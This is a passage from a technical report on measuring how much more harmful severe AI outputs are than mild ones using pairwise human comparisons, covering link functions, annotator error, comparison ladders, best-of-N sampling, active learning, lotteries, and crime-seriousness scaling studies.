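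Annotator errors make it hard to infer the size of a large gap in severity from a win rate. In a panel of 400, a win rate of 98.5% means six dissenters, which fits an enormous gap with six errors as well as it fits a moderate gap with none. Errors put a ceiling on agreement, so it stops rising even as the pairs become more lopsided. To find the ceiling, a developer can mix in comparisons with indisputable answers, like the known-answer questions that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes for monitoring annotators. Measuring a 1% error rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 such answers. The measured rate applies to severe harms only if annotators judge them as carefully as they answer the test questions.

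Only some kinds of carelessness produce a ceiling. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes two models of an unreliable annotator. In one, the annotator reverses a fixed share of answers. In the other, the annotator's judgements depend on the score gap multiplied by a personal factor, which is small for someone who pays little attention. Both models can fit an annotator who picks the worse response 80% of the time when the gap is 2, where a good annotator would do so 88% of the time. At a gap of 7, however, the reversal model predicts 89% and the scaling model 99%. A developer who has tested annotators only on ordinary pairs has no evidence about which model is right for severe ones.

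### Graded answers with fitted cut-points

Annotators can also say how much worse a response is. An ordered-response model assumes that the annotator perceives the score gap plus noise and reports the interval it falls in. Above one cut-point the answer is "slightly worse", above a higher one "worse", and above the highest "much worse". With logistic noise and a top cut-point c,

P("much worse") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − c))).

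The model estimates the cut-points together with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how large a gap "much worse" represents.

Graded answers stay informative at larger gaps than yes-or-no answers do. Suppose c is 3. At a gap of 4.6, 99% of annotators pick the same response as worse, but only 83% call it "much worse". That share reaches 99% at a gap of 7.6. If k is 1, the largest measurable harm ratio rises from about 100 to about 2,000. Beyond that, "much worse" also saturates, because the category covers every larger gap.

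Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested this approach on language models. They trained reward models from three base models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels run from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They compared ordered-response models with three rules of thumb that use hand-picked numbers to build preference strength into the Bradley-Terry training objective. An ordered-response model with symmetric cut-points had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark, so its advantage in ranking was uneven.

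It predicted the strength of preferences better than the hand-set methods did. On 448 held-out comparisons, its prediction was within one grade of the annotator's label 72.5% of the time. The best hand-set method was within one grade 48.7% of the time, even after the researchers fitted cut-points to its final scores.

The symmetric model also made fewer ranking errors than plain Bradley-Terry on one benchmark, 282 against 433, and the average score gap in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of the fall in the average gap could be a change of unit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training example in the right interval, multiplying all its scores and cut-points by the same number greater than 1 improves the fit. A penalty on large cut-points has to stop this growth, so the penalty helps to set the unit of the score.

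In another test, shifting the training labels by one grade barely changed the benchmark results, because the cut-points moved to compensate. This is useful if annotators are systematically harsh or lenient. It also means that "much worse" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm in the scores.

### Margins set by hand

A margin loss is one of the hand-set methods. It subtracts an amount m, called the margin, from the score gap during training, so the model has to score the two responses further apart to fit the same vote. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of language models from Meta, tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for preferences graded from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and also tried larger margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

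Suppose 90% of annotators mark A as significantly worse than B and the other 10% mark B as significantly worse. The best-fitting gap between A and B is 2.2 with no margin, 3.1 with a margin of 1, and 5.1 with a margin of 3. If k is 1, those gaps make A 9, 22 or 161 times as harmful as B, depending on the margin the developer picked. Recalibrating k with anchors can't undo this, because the margin stretches some gaps and leaves others unchanged.

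Margins helped a little with ranking. In a test on helpfulness, accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.7% with the larger margins, and average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%. But margins also pushed the scores towards two clusters, and larger margins had a stronger effect. A tail fitted to the upper cluster would therefore reflect the margin as much as the responses. Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

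### Estimating the link from the data

Some recent methods don't assume a specific link. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows any increasing link and shows when the votes still determine the scores, except for a scale shared by all prompts and a separate zero point for each prompt.

The argument rests on the fact that gaps add up. Suppose someone replaces every true gap u with a transformed gap m(u), and changes the link so that it predicts the same votes. The new gaps also have to be differences between scores, so the gap from A to C must still equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. This requires

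m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v),

and the only increasing functions that satisfy it for all u and v multiply by a constant. The transformation can therefore change only the unit.

The result requires prompts with at least three responses and a very rich set of comparisons. For every gap that occurs between two responses, some prompt must have a pair with that gap and a third response that extends it slightly, and the data must include all three pairs. For severe harms, this means comparing a catastrophic answer both with a mild one and with a slightly less catastrophic one. Even then, each prompt's scale has its own zero, so answers to different prompts can't be placed on a common scale.

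In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) add a measured quantity to the score gap, such as a sports team's advantage going into a match. If this quantity varies continuously, has a positive effect, and is independent of the noise, the gap can be inferred from how much of the quantity is needed to offset it. The quantity's range must also be wide enough to outweigh any combination of score gap and noise. Song and colleagues give an example in which the quantity is always large enough to decide the outcome by itself, so the votes give no precise information about the items.

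For harm, the quantity could be a sum of money. Annotators might compare a response with thefts of various sizes, from $100 upwards, and the developer would look for the sum at which they split evenly on which is worse. To place the reservoir plan on this scale, the developer would need a theft that people consider as bad as thousands of deaths, and there may be no such theft.

### Checking that gaps add up

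A developer can use the same additivity to test a particular link. Under the logistic link, the odds that A beats C must equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. The predictions differ under other links, as the table shows for two equal steps.

| A beats B and B beats C, each | A beats C, logistic | A beats C, normal | A beats C, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 85.2% |
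| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.9998% | 99.5% |

The check has to use human votes that compare A with C directly. In a cost model's scores, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C always equals the gap from A to C, whatever link function the developer chose, so only direct votes can show that the link is wrong.

If the two shorter steps are each 90%, a panel of 400 voting on A against C should contain about 20 dissenters under the Cauchy link, five under the logistic link and two under the normal link. A panel of that size could rule out Cauchy noise but could not distinguish the logistic link from the normal link. Distinguishing those two would take roughly 1,500 votes, even if the developer knew the two shorter steps exactly.

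The check loses power as win rates approach 100%. When each step has a 99% win rate, the logistic link predicts one dissenter in about 10,000 and the normal link predicts one in about 600,000, so most panels would contain no dissenters under either link. If annotators reverse 1% of their answers, the observed win rates become 98.99% and 99.00%, and no realistic number of votes will distinguish the two links.

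A failed check doesn't identify the cause. If A beats C less often than the logistic link predicts, the noise may have heavy tails or the annotators may be reversing some answers. In either case, the plain logistic fit understates large gaps, though by different amounts. Annotators may also judge different pairs by different standards. In the extreme, their preferences are circular, and Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can then reproduce them.

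*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a test of whether a set of comparisons fits a given link function. The test estimates scores from half of the votes and measures how far the predicted win rates are from those in the other half. Makur and Singh applied it to a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Both the logistic and normal links fitted well for small groups of chatbots. About 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the limit for a good fit, compared with about 60% when the group had 21 chatbots. But the test is a weak guide to the tail because it squares differences between win rates. Mistaking 99.9% for 99% adds about a thirtieth as much to the total as mistaking 75% for 70%. The theory behind the test also assumes that win rates stay away from 0% and 100%.

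A developer should therefore fit the logistic, normal and Cauchy links, each with and without an error rate, and discard any model that fails on held-out votes or the additivity check. They should then recalibrate k for each remaining model with the same anchors, since even the right link gives only score gaps, and report the full range of tail estimates. If the logistic and normal links both pass in the example above, the 1-in-10,000 harm is between 46 and 334 times the threshold harm. Even a tiny error rate widens this range. If one vote in 20,000 were a reversal, half of the dissent at that level would be spurious, and the upper figure would rise to about 517.

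Comparing responses that are a short step apart can narrow the range of estimates. The first table's unit is a step where 75% of annotators judge one response worse than another, which means the same thing under all three links. The logistic link puts the 1-in-10,000 output 8.4 steps above the threshold item, and the normal link puts it 5.5 steps above. A developer who can find responses spaced one step apart between the threshold item and that output can count the steps instead of inferring their number from a few dissenting annotators.

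## Collecting comparisons that reach severe harms

Suppose the true score gap between the reservoir plan and a mild insult is 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, about one annotator in 22,000 would mark the insult as worse. A panel of 1,000 would probably be unanimous whether the gap were 8, 10 or 20, so asking more people to compare these two responses is a very slow way to measure it. A developer can do much better by choosing other pairs.

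### How much one comparison reveals

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much an observation narrows an estimate. For one Bradley-Terry comparison it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator picks the more harmful item, as Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues show in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026). The information is 0.25 when the two items are equally harmful, 0.105 at a gap of 2, 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. After n comparisons, the standard error of the gap is roughly

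SE = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)).

Measuring a gap of 10 to a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about 88,000 direct comparisons. Only about four of the annotators would dissent, and the estimate depends on them.

A ladder is cheaper. The developer finds four items between the insult and the plan, spaced so that each is 2 above the one before, and asks annotators to compare neighbours only. The five steps have independent errors, so their variances add. Each step can have a variance of 0.05 if the total is to be 0.25, which takes about 190 comparisons per step and 950 in all. In general, if steps of size s make up a total gap G,

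comparisons needed = (G / SE)² / (s² × p(1 − p)),

where p is the agreement expected at a gap of s. The table applies this to a gap of 10.

| Steps | Gap per step | Agreement on each step | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% | 2,400 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 92% | 910 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 950 |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 2,000 |

The best gap between neighboring items is about 2.4, but anything between 2 and 3 is nearly as good. Adding even one item halfway up the scale cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 36. The developer would need a small pilot study to roughly place candidate items on the scale. For the reservoir plan, the intermediate items might be poisoning plans that could sicken a household, an apartment block or a small town.

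A ladder's weakness is that a small error in the link function recurs at every step. Random errors partly cancel, so five steps with a standard error of 0.22 each give a total standard error of about 0.5. An error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step also adds up to 0.5, and collecting more votes will not reduce it.

Under the earlier calibration, an item that 75% of annotators judge worse than another is twice as harmful. With 88% agreement on each of five steps, the top item is about 550 times as harmful as the bottom one under the logistic link and 430 times under the normal link. On a ladder four times as long, the two estimates would differ by a factor of 2.7. A direct comparison of the top and bottom items is far more sensitive to the choice of link. If one annotator in 22,000 dissents, the top item is 550 times as harmful under the logistic link and 56 times under the normal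 link.

A ladder also reduces the error from careless answers. If annotators reverse 1% of their judgements, a true gap of 2 is estimated as 1.93, so the five steps add up to 9.6 instead of 10, whereas comparing the two ends directly gives 4.6. But we can't tell from a ladder whether k is the same on every rung.

### Items that annotators always judge worse

Without intermediate items, the fit can fail. If all ten annotators in a panel mark the plan as worse than the insult, a larger gap s always fits the votes better, so the gap has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the data most probable).

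The same thing can happen to whole groups of items. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) builds on a condition that Ford published in 1957. The estimates are all finite if and only if the items cannot be divided into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. If annotators judged every severe response worse than every mild one they compared it with, the fitted distance between the two groups would be infinite, however many comparisons were made within each group. A single vote the other way could make the distance finite, but that vote might be a misclick, and it would largely determine the size of the distance.

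The usual remedy is regularization, which penalises large scores. For example, subtracting s²/8 from the log-likelihood is equivalent to assuming beforehand that gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The best-fitting gap is then 2.6 after 10 unanimous votes, 4.5 after 100 and 6.4 after 1,000. If k is 1, these gaps imply that the plan is about 14, 90 and 620 times as harmful as the insult, respectively.

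Those figures depend on the penalty and the number of votes, and hardly at all on the plan. After ten unanimous votes, a response with a true gap of 8 and one with a true gap of 15 would both get an estimate of 2.6, although the second is about 1,100 times as harmful if k is 1. The penalty pulls both estimates towards the middle of the scale. This effect is strongest for items with few comparisons, and rare severe harms are likely to have few. Jayasinghe and colleagues use a penalty of this kind because it steadies rankings when data are sparse, but it also leads to underestimates of the tail.

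### Coverage across prompts and severities

Coverage is the extent to which the comparisons connect the items whose gaps the developer wants to know. Butler and Whelan test for it by following chains of results, where A beat B, B beat C and so on. If no chain runs between two items in either direction, the data don't constrain the probability that one would beat the other.

When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, their votes can't show how harmful those responses are relative to responses to other prompts. Each prompt's scores include a constant that the votes don't determine, as with the reservoir answers and the insults earlier.

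Whitfill and Slocum show that these constants don't affect the ranking of language models. The constants do affect a tail estimate, though, because it pools responses to many prompts. If k is 1 and a cost model places all the reservoir responses 3 too low, their estimated harms will be 20 times too small, and some may fall below the threshold for the tail.

Comparisons across prompts fix this. One efficient way to make them is to place a response from each prompt on a shared ladder. If the rungs are 2 apart, every response within the ladder's range is within 1 of some rung, and 100 comparisons with that rung give a standard error of at most 0.23. For 1,000 prompts, this would take 100,000 comparisons, so the developer would probably start with the prompts that can produce severe harm.

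The data also has to contain severe responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 is severe, and a developer collects 100,000 pairs at random. The pairs will contain about 20 severe responses, and if severe responses occur independently, the chance that any pair contains two of them is about 1 in 1,000. Real datasets contain more of these pairs because developers collect harmful requests on purpose, and harmful answers are more common for those requests. Still, without comparisons between severe responses, a cost model can rank them only by extrapolating from milder ones, so somebody has to write or elicit severe responses deliberately.

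### Picking the worst of N

Developers can get more extreme responses through best-of-N sampling. They draw N responses to a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. For a cost model, they would pick the most harmful response.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which scores a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such pairs when the picker never makes a mistake. The clearest case is one where the developer draws the other response separately. Let F be the share of responses to the prompt that are no more harmful than the one being scored. If no single response is common, their formula reduces to

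score = (N − 1) × ln(F) + a constant for the prompt.

The formula contains the response's rank among the other responses but not its harm, because the picker makes no errors. All the apparent disagreement arises by chance, when the separately drawn response is more harmful than the worst of the N.

This compresses the tail of the scores. With N = 4, the median response and the 1-in-100 worst response are 2.0 apart, but the 1-in-100 and 1-in-10,000 worst are only 0.03 apart. The second gap is so small because ln(F) can't rise above zero, which caps the scores even if the harms follow a power law.

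Now suppose the developer pairs the most harmful of four responses with the least harmful of another four. The score becomes (N − 1) × ln(F/(1 − F)), plus a constant, with N = 4. The gap in score between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-10,000 worst responses is 13.8, and the tail is exponential. The responses and their ranking have not changed, so the shape of the tail comes from the pairing rule.

Most developers draw both responses from the same set of N. The pick is then always more harmful than its partner, as in Ford's condition, so no finite scores give the best fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the network's scores have a limit, the learned gaps approach those from the separate draws as N grows.

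They also find a trade-off in choosing N. The gaps between learned scores grow in proportion to N, which makes ranking errors less likely. But a larger N concentrates the comparisons on a few extreme responses, and their measure of coverage can shrink exponentially. On synthetic data, a large N gave better accuracy when there were few comparisons, while N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10% when there were 131,072. With real prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 were as good as 8,192 with N = 2, although the N = 2 dataset needed only half as many generated responses.

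For safety data, they advise generating many mediocre responses, which are flawed but not obviously dangerous, because these lie between the harmful and acceptable ones. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy improved most when they drew more responses from around the 15th percentile of quality, and fell substantially when they drew more from around the 85th. Like a ladder, this method fills in the middle, but in their formula, adding responses between two others increases the score gap between those two, even though their harms haven't changed. The method can therefore improve a ranking while making the score gaps a worse measure of harm.

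### Letting an algorithm choose the pairs

A developer can also use active learning, which means choosing each pair based on the votes so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as an experimental design problem of choosing the comparison and annotator that would add the most information within the budget. The choice of annotator matters for severe harms because a virologist may see a difference between two protocols that other people would miss.

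Which comparisons are most useful depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, try to identify the better response in each pair. Their simpler algorithm calculates a confidence interval for the gap between the two responses in every pair, then picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. Near-ties therefore get most of the votes. In one example with d independent gaps, all equal to 1 except for one small gap ε, the number of votes needed grows like d/ε² for a standard method and like d + 1/ε² for theirs.

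That method orders items efficiently, but it stops comparing widely separated pairs before it has measured the gap between them precisely. If the interval for the gap between the plan and the insult runs from 3 to 12, the order is settled and the algorithm stops comparing that pair, even though, with k = 1, the plan could still be anywhere from 20 to 160,000 times as harmful as the insult.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends almost the opposite. Its two new methods choose pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in quality, on the grounds that such pairs give a cleaner signal. Thirty language models generated the responses, and another language model judged them. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way did better than chatbots trained on 60,000 random pairs.

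Melikidze and colleagues got less dramatic results for reward models. On a benchmark where the untrained model scored 0.29, training on random pairs added 0.28 and the better of the new methods added 0.34. Always pairing the same weak model with the same strong one added only 0.10, although this worked very well for training chatbots. They conclude that reward models need variety more than large gaps.

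Neither paper tests whether the learned gaps have the right size. Near-ties are inefficient for that test because each one covers too short a step, and very large gaps work poorly because almost no voters dissent. In the ladder calculation, gaps of 2 to 3 work best.

A ranking can be good even when the gaps between items are badly distorted. Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the outcomes in a moderately noisy simulation with coin flips and found little effect on the ranking. The same coin flips would make a true gap of 2 look like 1.2, and no directly compared pair would appear more than 1.7 apart, however large its true gap.

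Using a language model as the judge adds another risk. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that active selection changes the mix of pairs, so it can expose errors that balance out in ordinary data. Suppose a judge is too lenient towards technical plans and too harsh on swearing. The two errors might roughly cancel in a random sample. But an algorithm that selects for severe harms would collect mostly technical plans, so the judge's leniency would make the tail look less severe than it is.

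### When better gaps stop helping

Suppose a developer uses a ladder to measure a gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.5, and estimates k as 1 with a standard error of 0.1. The logarithm of the harm ratio is k times the gap. The uncertainty in the gap contributes 0.5 to the logarithm's standard error, and the uncertainty in k contributes 1.0, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in the harm ratio. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce only the uncertainty from the gap, which is the smaller of the two.

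At that point, the budget is better spent on data about magnitude. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of dividing a fixed annotation budget between pairwise preferences and ground-truth labels. Their method learns the division from the data, and they prove that its estimates are as precise as possible when the sample is large. Ground-truth labels for catastrophes are rarely available, so the developer may have to ask people about magnitude in some other way.

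### Comparing lotteries

In lotteries, the gambles described earlier, annotators compare risks instead of certain outcomes. Under expected utility theory, which ranks risks by their average badness, someone who considers a certainty of harm A as bad as a 1% chance of harm B must regard B as 100 times as bad as A. The annotator never has to state this ratio, because it follows from the probability in the question.

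Whitfill and Slocum list the axioms this requires. The annotator can rank any two options and ranks them consistently. No outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. And if the annotator prefers one option to another, mixing each with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change the preference.

The lotteries need to mix harms from different prompts, because the two developers in the proof of Theorem 4.1 could agree on every lottery among the medical answers and every lottery among the style answers but still disagree about how much medicine matters relative to style.

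Lotteries use votes efficiently because the developer can adjust the probability until annotators split evenly, when each vote is most informative. Suppose B is 100 times as harmful as A, k is 1, and annotators respond to the logarithm of expected harm. With 400 lottery votes near the even split, the standard error of the log harm ratio is 0.1. With 400 direct comparisons of A and B, it is 0.5, even if the developer already knows k.

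Lotteries can also reveal k without any anchors. Raising the chance of B from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected harm by exactly ten. If this raises the share of annotators who judge the lottery worse than A from 50% to 91%, k is 1. If the share rises only to 82%, k is 1.5. The probability serves the same purpose as the measured quantity in Song and colleagues' method. However, lotteries are harder to think about than single responses, so annotators may be noisier when judging them, and the resulting k may be too large for ordinary comparisons.

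For very severe harms, the developer can chain lotteries. If A is as bad as a 1% chance of B, and B is as bad as a 1% chance of C, then C is 10,000 times as bad as A, and annotators never have to imagine a probability of 1 in 10,000. But errors multiply along the chain. An annotator who treats a stated 1% as 5% actually regards B as 20 times as bad as A, and C as 400 times as bad as A.

### Trading off numbers of people

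Comparisons can vary the number of people harmed instead of the probability. Health economists call this a person trade-off. A researcher might ask whether it is worse for one person to die or for 50 people to lose a hand, then vary the second number until respondents are evenly split. If that happens at 50, one death counts as much as 50 lost hands.

The calculation assumes that harms add up, so that 50 lost hands are 50 times as bad as one. A developer who measures harm in people injured has already made this assumption, but the annotators may not share it. The developer can use a chain of questions to check whether their answers are consistent. If a death equals 50 lost hands, and a lost hand equals 20 broken arms, then a death should equal 1,000 broken arms. If annotators asked directly say 200 broken arms, the answers don't form a single scale, and the developer should report the range.

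Some people refuse to trade a death against any number of minor injuries. Others may barely react to the difference between 10,000 and 100,000 victims, the range that matters most for the tail. In addition, respondents judge outcomes, whereas a cost model scores text, so someone still has to estimate how many people a response would hurt and how badly.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Money is another possible scale. For the CardinalPrefs dataset, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected over 25,000 judgements on pairs of chatbot responses. The labellers ranked the two responses and stated the most they would pay to get the better one. Some instead gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers reported that giving a value as well as a ranking took 6% to 10% longer than ranking alone. They agreed about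 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them labelled.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the stated values and another on the rankings alone. On held-out pairs, the first model's mean squared error in predicting the stated values was 55.92% lower than the second's. The first model had an advantage, because only it was trained on those values. Even so, the result shows that the stated values contain some learnable information that the rankings lack.

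A second experiment is closer to the choice a developer faces. Labellers considered two models that differed on three prompts and said which they preferred overall. The method using stated values picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the method using rankings. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, stated values led to the right choice 92% of the time and rankings 33%.

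In full-scale training, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighting each pair by its stated value raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%, so the extra information mainly helped with the pairs that mattered more to people.

None of these comparisons involves severe harm. Whitfill and Slocum's example of a high value, 6.34, comes from a chat in which a user asked about data structures and got a spreadsheet error message in reply. Their example of a low value, 0.13, is a choice between two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". The distribution of values has thin tails, but data from ordinary chats like these are weak evidence of how catastrophes would be distributed.

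Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's values by their standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale. This would also distort the values when the tail is heavy. If the tail index is 0.5 or more, the true standard deviation is infinite, and a labeller who happened to see one catastrophe would have all their other values squeezed towards zero.

They also wrongly use the shape of the distribution as evidence against Bradley-Terry. They argue that the model implies logistic values, whereas the observed values have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. But Bradley-Terry makes an assumption only about the noise when people judge the same pair repeatedly, not about how true gaps vary between pairs. If half of the pairs had a gap of 0.1 and the other half a gap of 1, the model could still predict every choice frequency perfectly. A fair test would collect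 many people's values for a single pair and examine their spread, but each training pair in CardinalPrefs has only one labeller.

Severe harms raise a further problem because people can't pay more than they have. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeller. That is reasonable for a better explanation of data structures, but the amount a labeller would pay to avoid a response that could kill thousands would reflect their savings, and every harm above some level would get the same price. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds no major difference between stated and real payments, but nobody can test this for a catastrophe.

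### Indirect signals of strength

The easiest information about magnitude to collect is what annotators reveal without being asked. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method called ResponseRank in simulations of response times. It sorts comparisons by a signal of preference strength, such as speed or agreement between annotators, but only within groups where the signal should be comparable, such as comparisons by one annotator. It then trains a reward model so that comparisons with stronger signals tend to get larger score gaps.

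The method uses only the order of the signals, but ordering the gaps between them can reveal a lot about how large those gaps are. If people find the step from A to B as large as the step from B to C, then B lies halfway between A and C. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Suppes and Winet showing that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of differences determines the whole scale apart from its zero and unit.

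On real data, the results depended heavily on how Kaufmann and colleagues measured preference strength. They used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison. When they measured strength by how much the annotators agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on an outside benchmark than a plain Bradley-Terry model. It also matched the plain model with about 30% fewer pairs. The annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the annotators also had to fill in other fields.

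Agreement among four people barely distinguishes one large gap from another. Under Bradley-Terry, all four pick the more harmful response 60% of the time at a gap of 2, 97% at a gap of 5 and almost always at a gap of 10. The method would therefore leave most of the severe harms tied at the top. Agreement also has the same weakness as response times, because it measures how easy the choice is.

A developer could instead ask annotators directly about differences in severity, such as whether the gap between two plans is larger than the gap between two insults. These comparisons stay informative at any level of severity, but annotators have to keep four responses in mind.

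The table compares the options. The vote counts are for the examples above.

| Type of data | What it identifies | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of distant items | Their order, and the gap only with a huge panel | 88,000 votes for a gap of 10 | Careless answers cap the gap |
| Ladder | The score gap, if the link is right | 950 votes for a gap of 10, plus finding the rungs | Link errors add up |
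| Comparisons across prompts | A common zero for different prompts | About 100 votes per prompt | Annotators may judge unlike harms by different standards |
| Worst-of-N pairs | Rank within a prompt | N generated responses per pair | N and the pairing rule shape the tail |
| Actively chosen near-ties | Order, with fewer votes | Recalculating uncertainty as votes arrive | Large gaps stay unmeasured |
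| Lotteries | Ratios of badness, and k | Several probabilities for each pair of harms | People misjudge small probabilities |
| Person trade-offs | Ratios of harm per person | Several numbers for each pair of harms | Weak response to large numbers, and refusals |
| Willingness to pay | The money value of a difference | 6% to 10% more time per comparison | Budgets cap the answers |
| Agreement or response time | The order of gaps | Several annotators per pair, or a timer | Measures how easy the choice is |

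## How people judge very large and very rare harms

Ladders, lotteries and person trade-offs only work if annotators' judgements stay sensitive to the size of a harm as harms grow. Researchers have studied such judgements for about a century, mostly with crimes, wars and disasters. People agree fairly well on which harms are worse, but much less on how much worse they are.

### Scaling the seriousness of crimes

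For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 University of Chicago students to mark the more serious offence in all 171 pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. He used a normal link to turn the share of students choosing each offence in a pair into seriousness scores, which fitted the votes quite well. For example, the scores implied that 83% of students would rate seduction, then an offence, as worse than forgery, and 82% did. A few predictions were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

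The order at the top of the scale was less certain. In the direct comparison, 56% of the students rated homicide as worse than rape, but the scores, which also used each crime's comparisons with the other 17 offences, put rape first. Thurstone thought the reversal might be due to chance. He also warned that he was measuring how serious people judged the crimes to be, and that these judgments could be quite wrong as a guide to the consequences.

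The psychologist S. S. Stevens preferred to ask for numbers directly. In his method, magnitude estimation, a researcher gives one stimulus a number, say 10 for a dim light, and people rate other stimuli in proportion, so a light that looks twice as bright gets 20. The answers usually follow a power law:

felt intensity = constant × (physical intensity)^β.

If β is 0.5, a light must be four times as intense to look twice as bright.

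In 1964 the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang had students, police officers and judges rate delinquent acts using magnitude estimation. Wolfgang and colleagues later ran the National Survey of Crime Severity, which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 1985. Interviewers told 60,000 people that stealing a parked bicycle scored 10 and asked them to rate other crimes in proportion. Each person rated 25 of the 204 crimes on the full list. The published scores use the theft of $1 as their unit.

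Miethe (1984), in *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime*, calls agreement between social groups about the seriousness of crimes one of criminology's most consistent findings. But people who rank crimes in the same order can still disagree about how far apart they are. The Bureau of Justice Statistics describes a 1980 study in which the ratings of 25 Norwegian students correlated at 0.90 with those of Canadians but rose much faster from minor to serious offences. On the fitted curve, when the Norwegians rated one offence 100 times as serious as another, the Canadians rated it only 17 times as serious. A developer who treated such ratings as amounts of harm would get a tail index about 40% lower from the Canadians' ratings than from the Norwegians'.

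### What comparison scores measure

Psychologists have often scaled the same items by both paired comparison and direct estimate. Stevens (1966) reviewed this work in *A metric for the social consensus* and argued that scores from paired comparisons are roughly the logarithm of direct estimates. The usual explanation is that people's estimates vary more as they get larger. Someone who can't decide whether to rate a minor crime 5 or 6 will also hesitate between 50 and 60 for a grave one. Crimes rated 5 and 10 are then as easy to tell apart as crimes rated 50 and 100, so paired comparisons give both pairs the same difference in score.

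In the national survey, vagrancy scored 0.3, a theft of $100 scored 3.6 and a fatal stabbing scored 35.7. The theft is less than a tenth of the way from vagrancy to the stabbing on this direct-estimate scale, but would be about halfway on a logarithmic comparison scale.

This is Weber's law for felt severity. To get Weber's law for actual harm, we also need felt severity to rise as a fixed power of harm. Suppose it does, with exponent β, and annotators perceive the logarithm of felt severity with logistic noise of scale s. The scale factor is then

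k = s / β.

Measuring k with two anchors therefore already accounts for β, however small β is. Compression causes errors when β differs between the anchors and the tail, because k then differs too.

The anchors also have to measure the right kind of harm. *Pain, Suffering, and Jury Awards*, a study of what crime costs its victims, describes how Phillips and Votey tried in 1981 to convert seriousness scores into dollars by fitting a log-linear relationship to a few crimes with known costs. Most of those costs were out-of-pocket losses, so the result did not properly account for the risk of injury and death.

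Thefts are a good test of whether β is constant, because their size is known. Across all thefts in the national survey, β was 0.27, so a theft ten times as large seemed 1.9 times as serious. The table gives β for each tenfold step in size.

| Amount stolen | Severity score | β since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.7 | |
| $100 | 3.6 | 0.33 |
| $1,000 | 6.9 | 0.28 |
| $10,000 | 10.9 | 0.20 |

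The survey's researchers found no significant departure from a single power law, but they tested only five amounts. If the decline is real and s stays the same, k is about 1.6 times as large in the last step as in the first. A score gap that represents a factor of 100 at the lower k would represent a factor of about 1,900 at the higher k.

For some other crimes, a more harmful version scored lower than a less harmful one. In *The Severity of Crime* (1984), a Bureau of Justice Statistics bulletin on the same survey, arson scored 12.7 when it caused $10,000 of damage, 24.9 at $100,000 and 22.3 at $500,000. A bomb that injured 20 people scored 30.5, while one that injured a single person scored 33.0. The bulletin suggests this happened because nobody rated all 204 crimes, so people who rated one version may not have had the other to compare it with.

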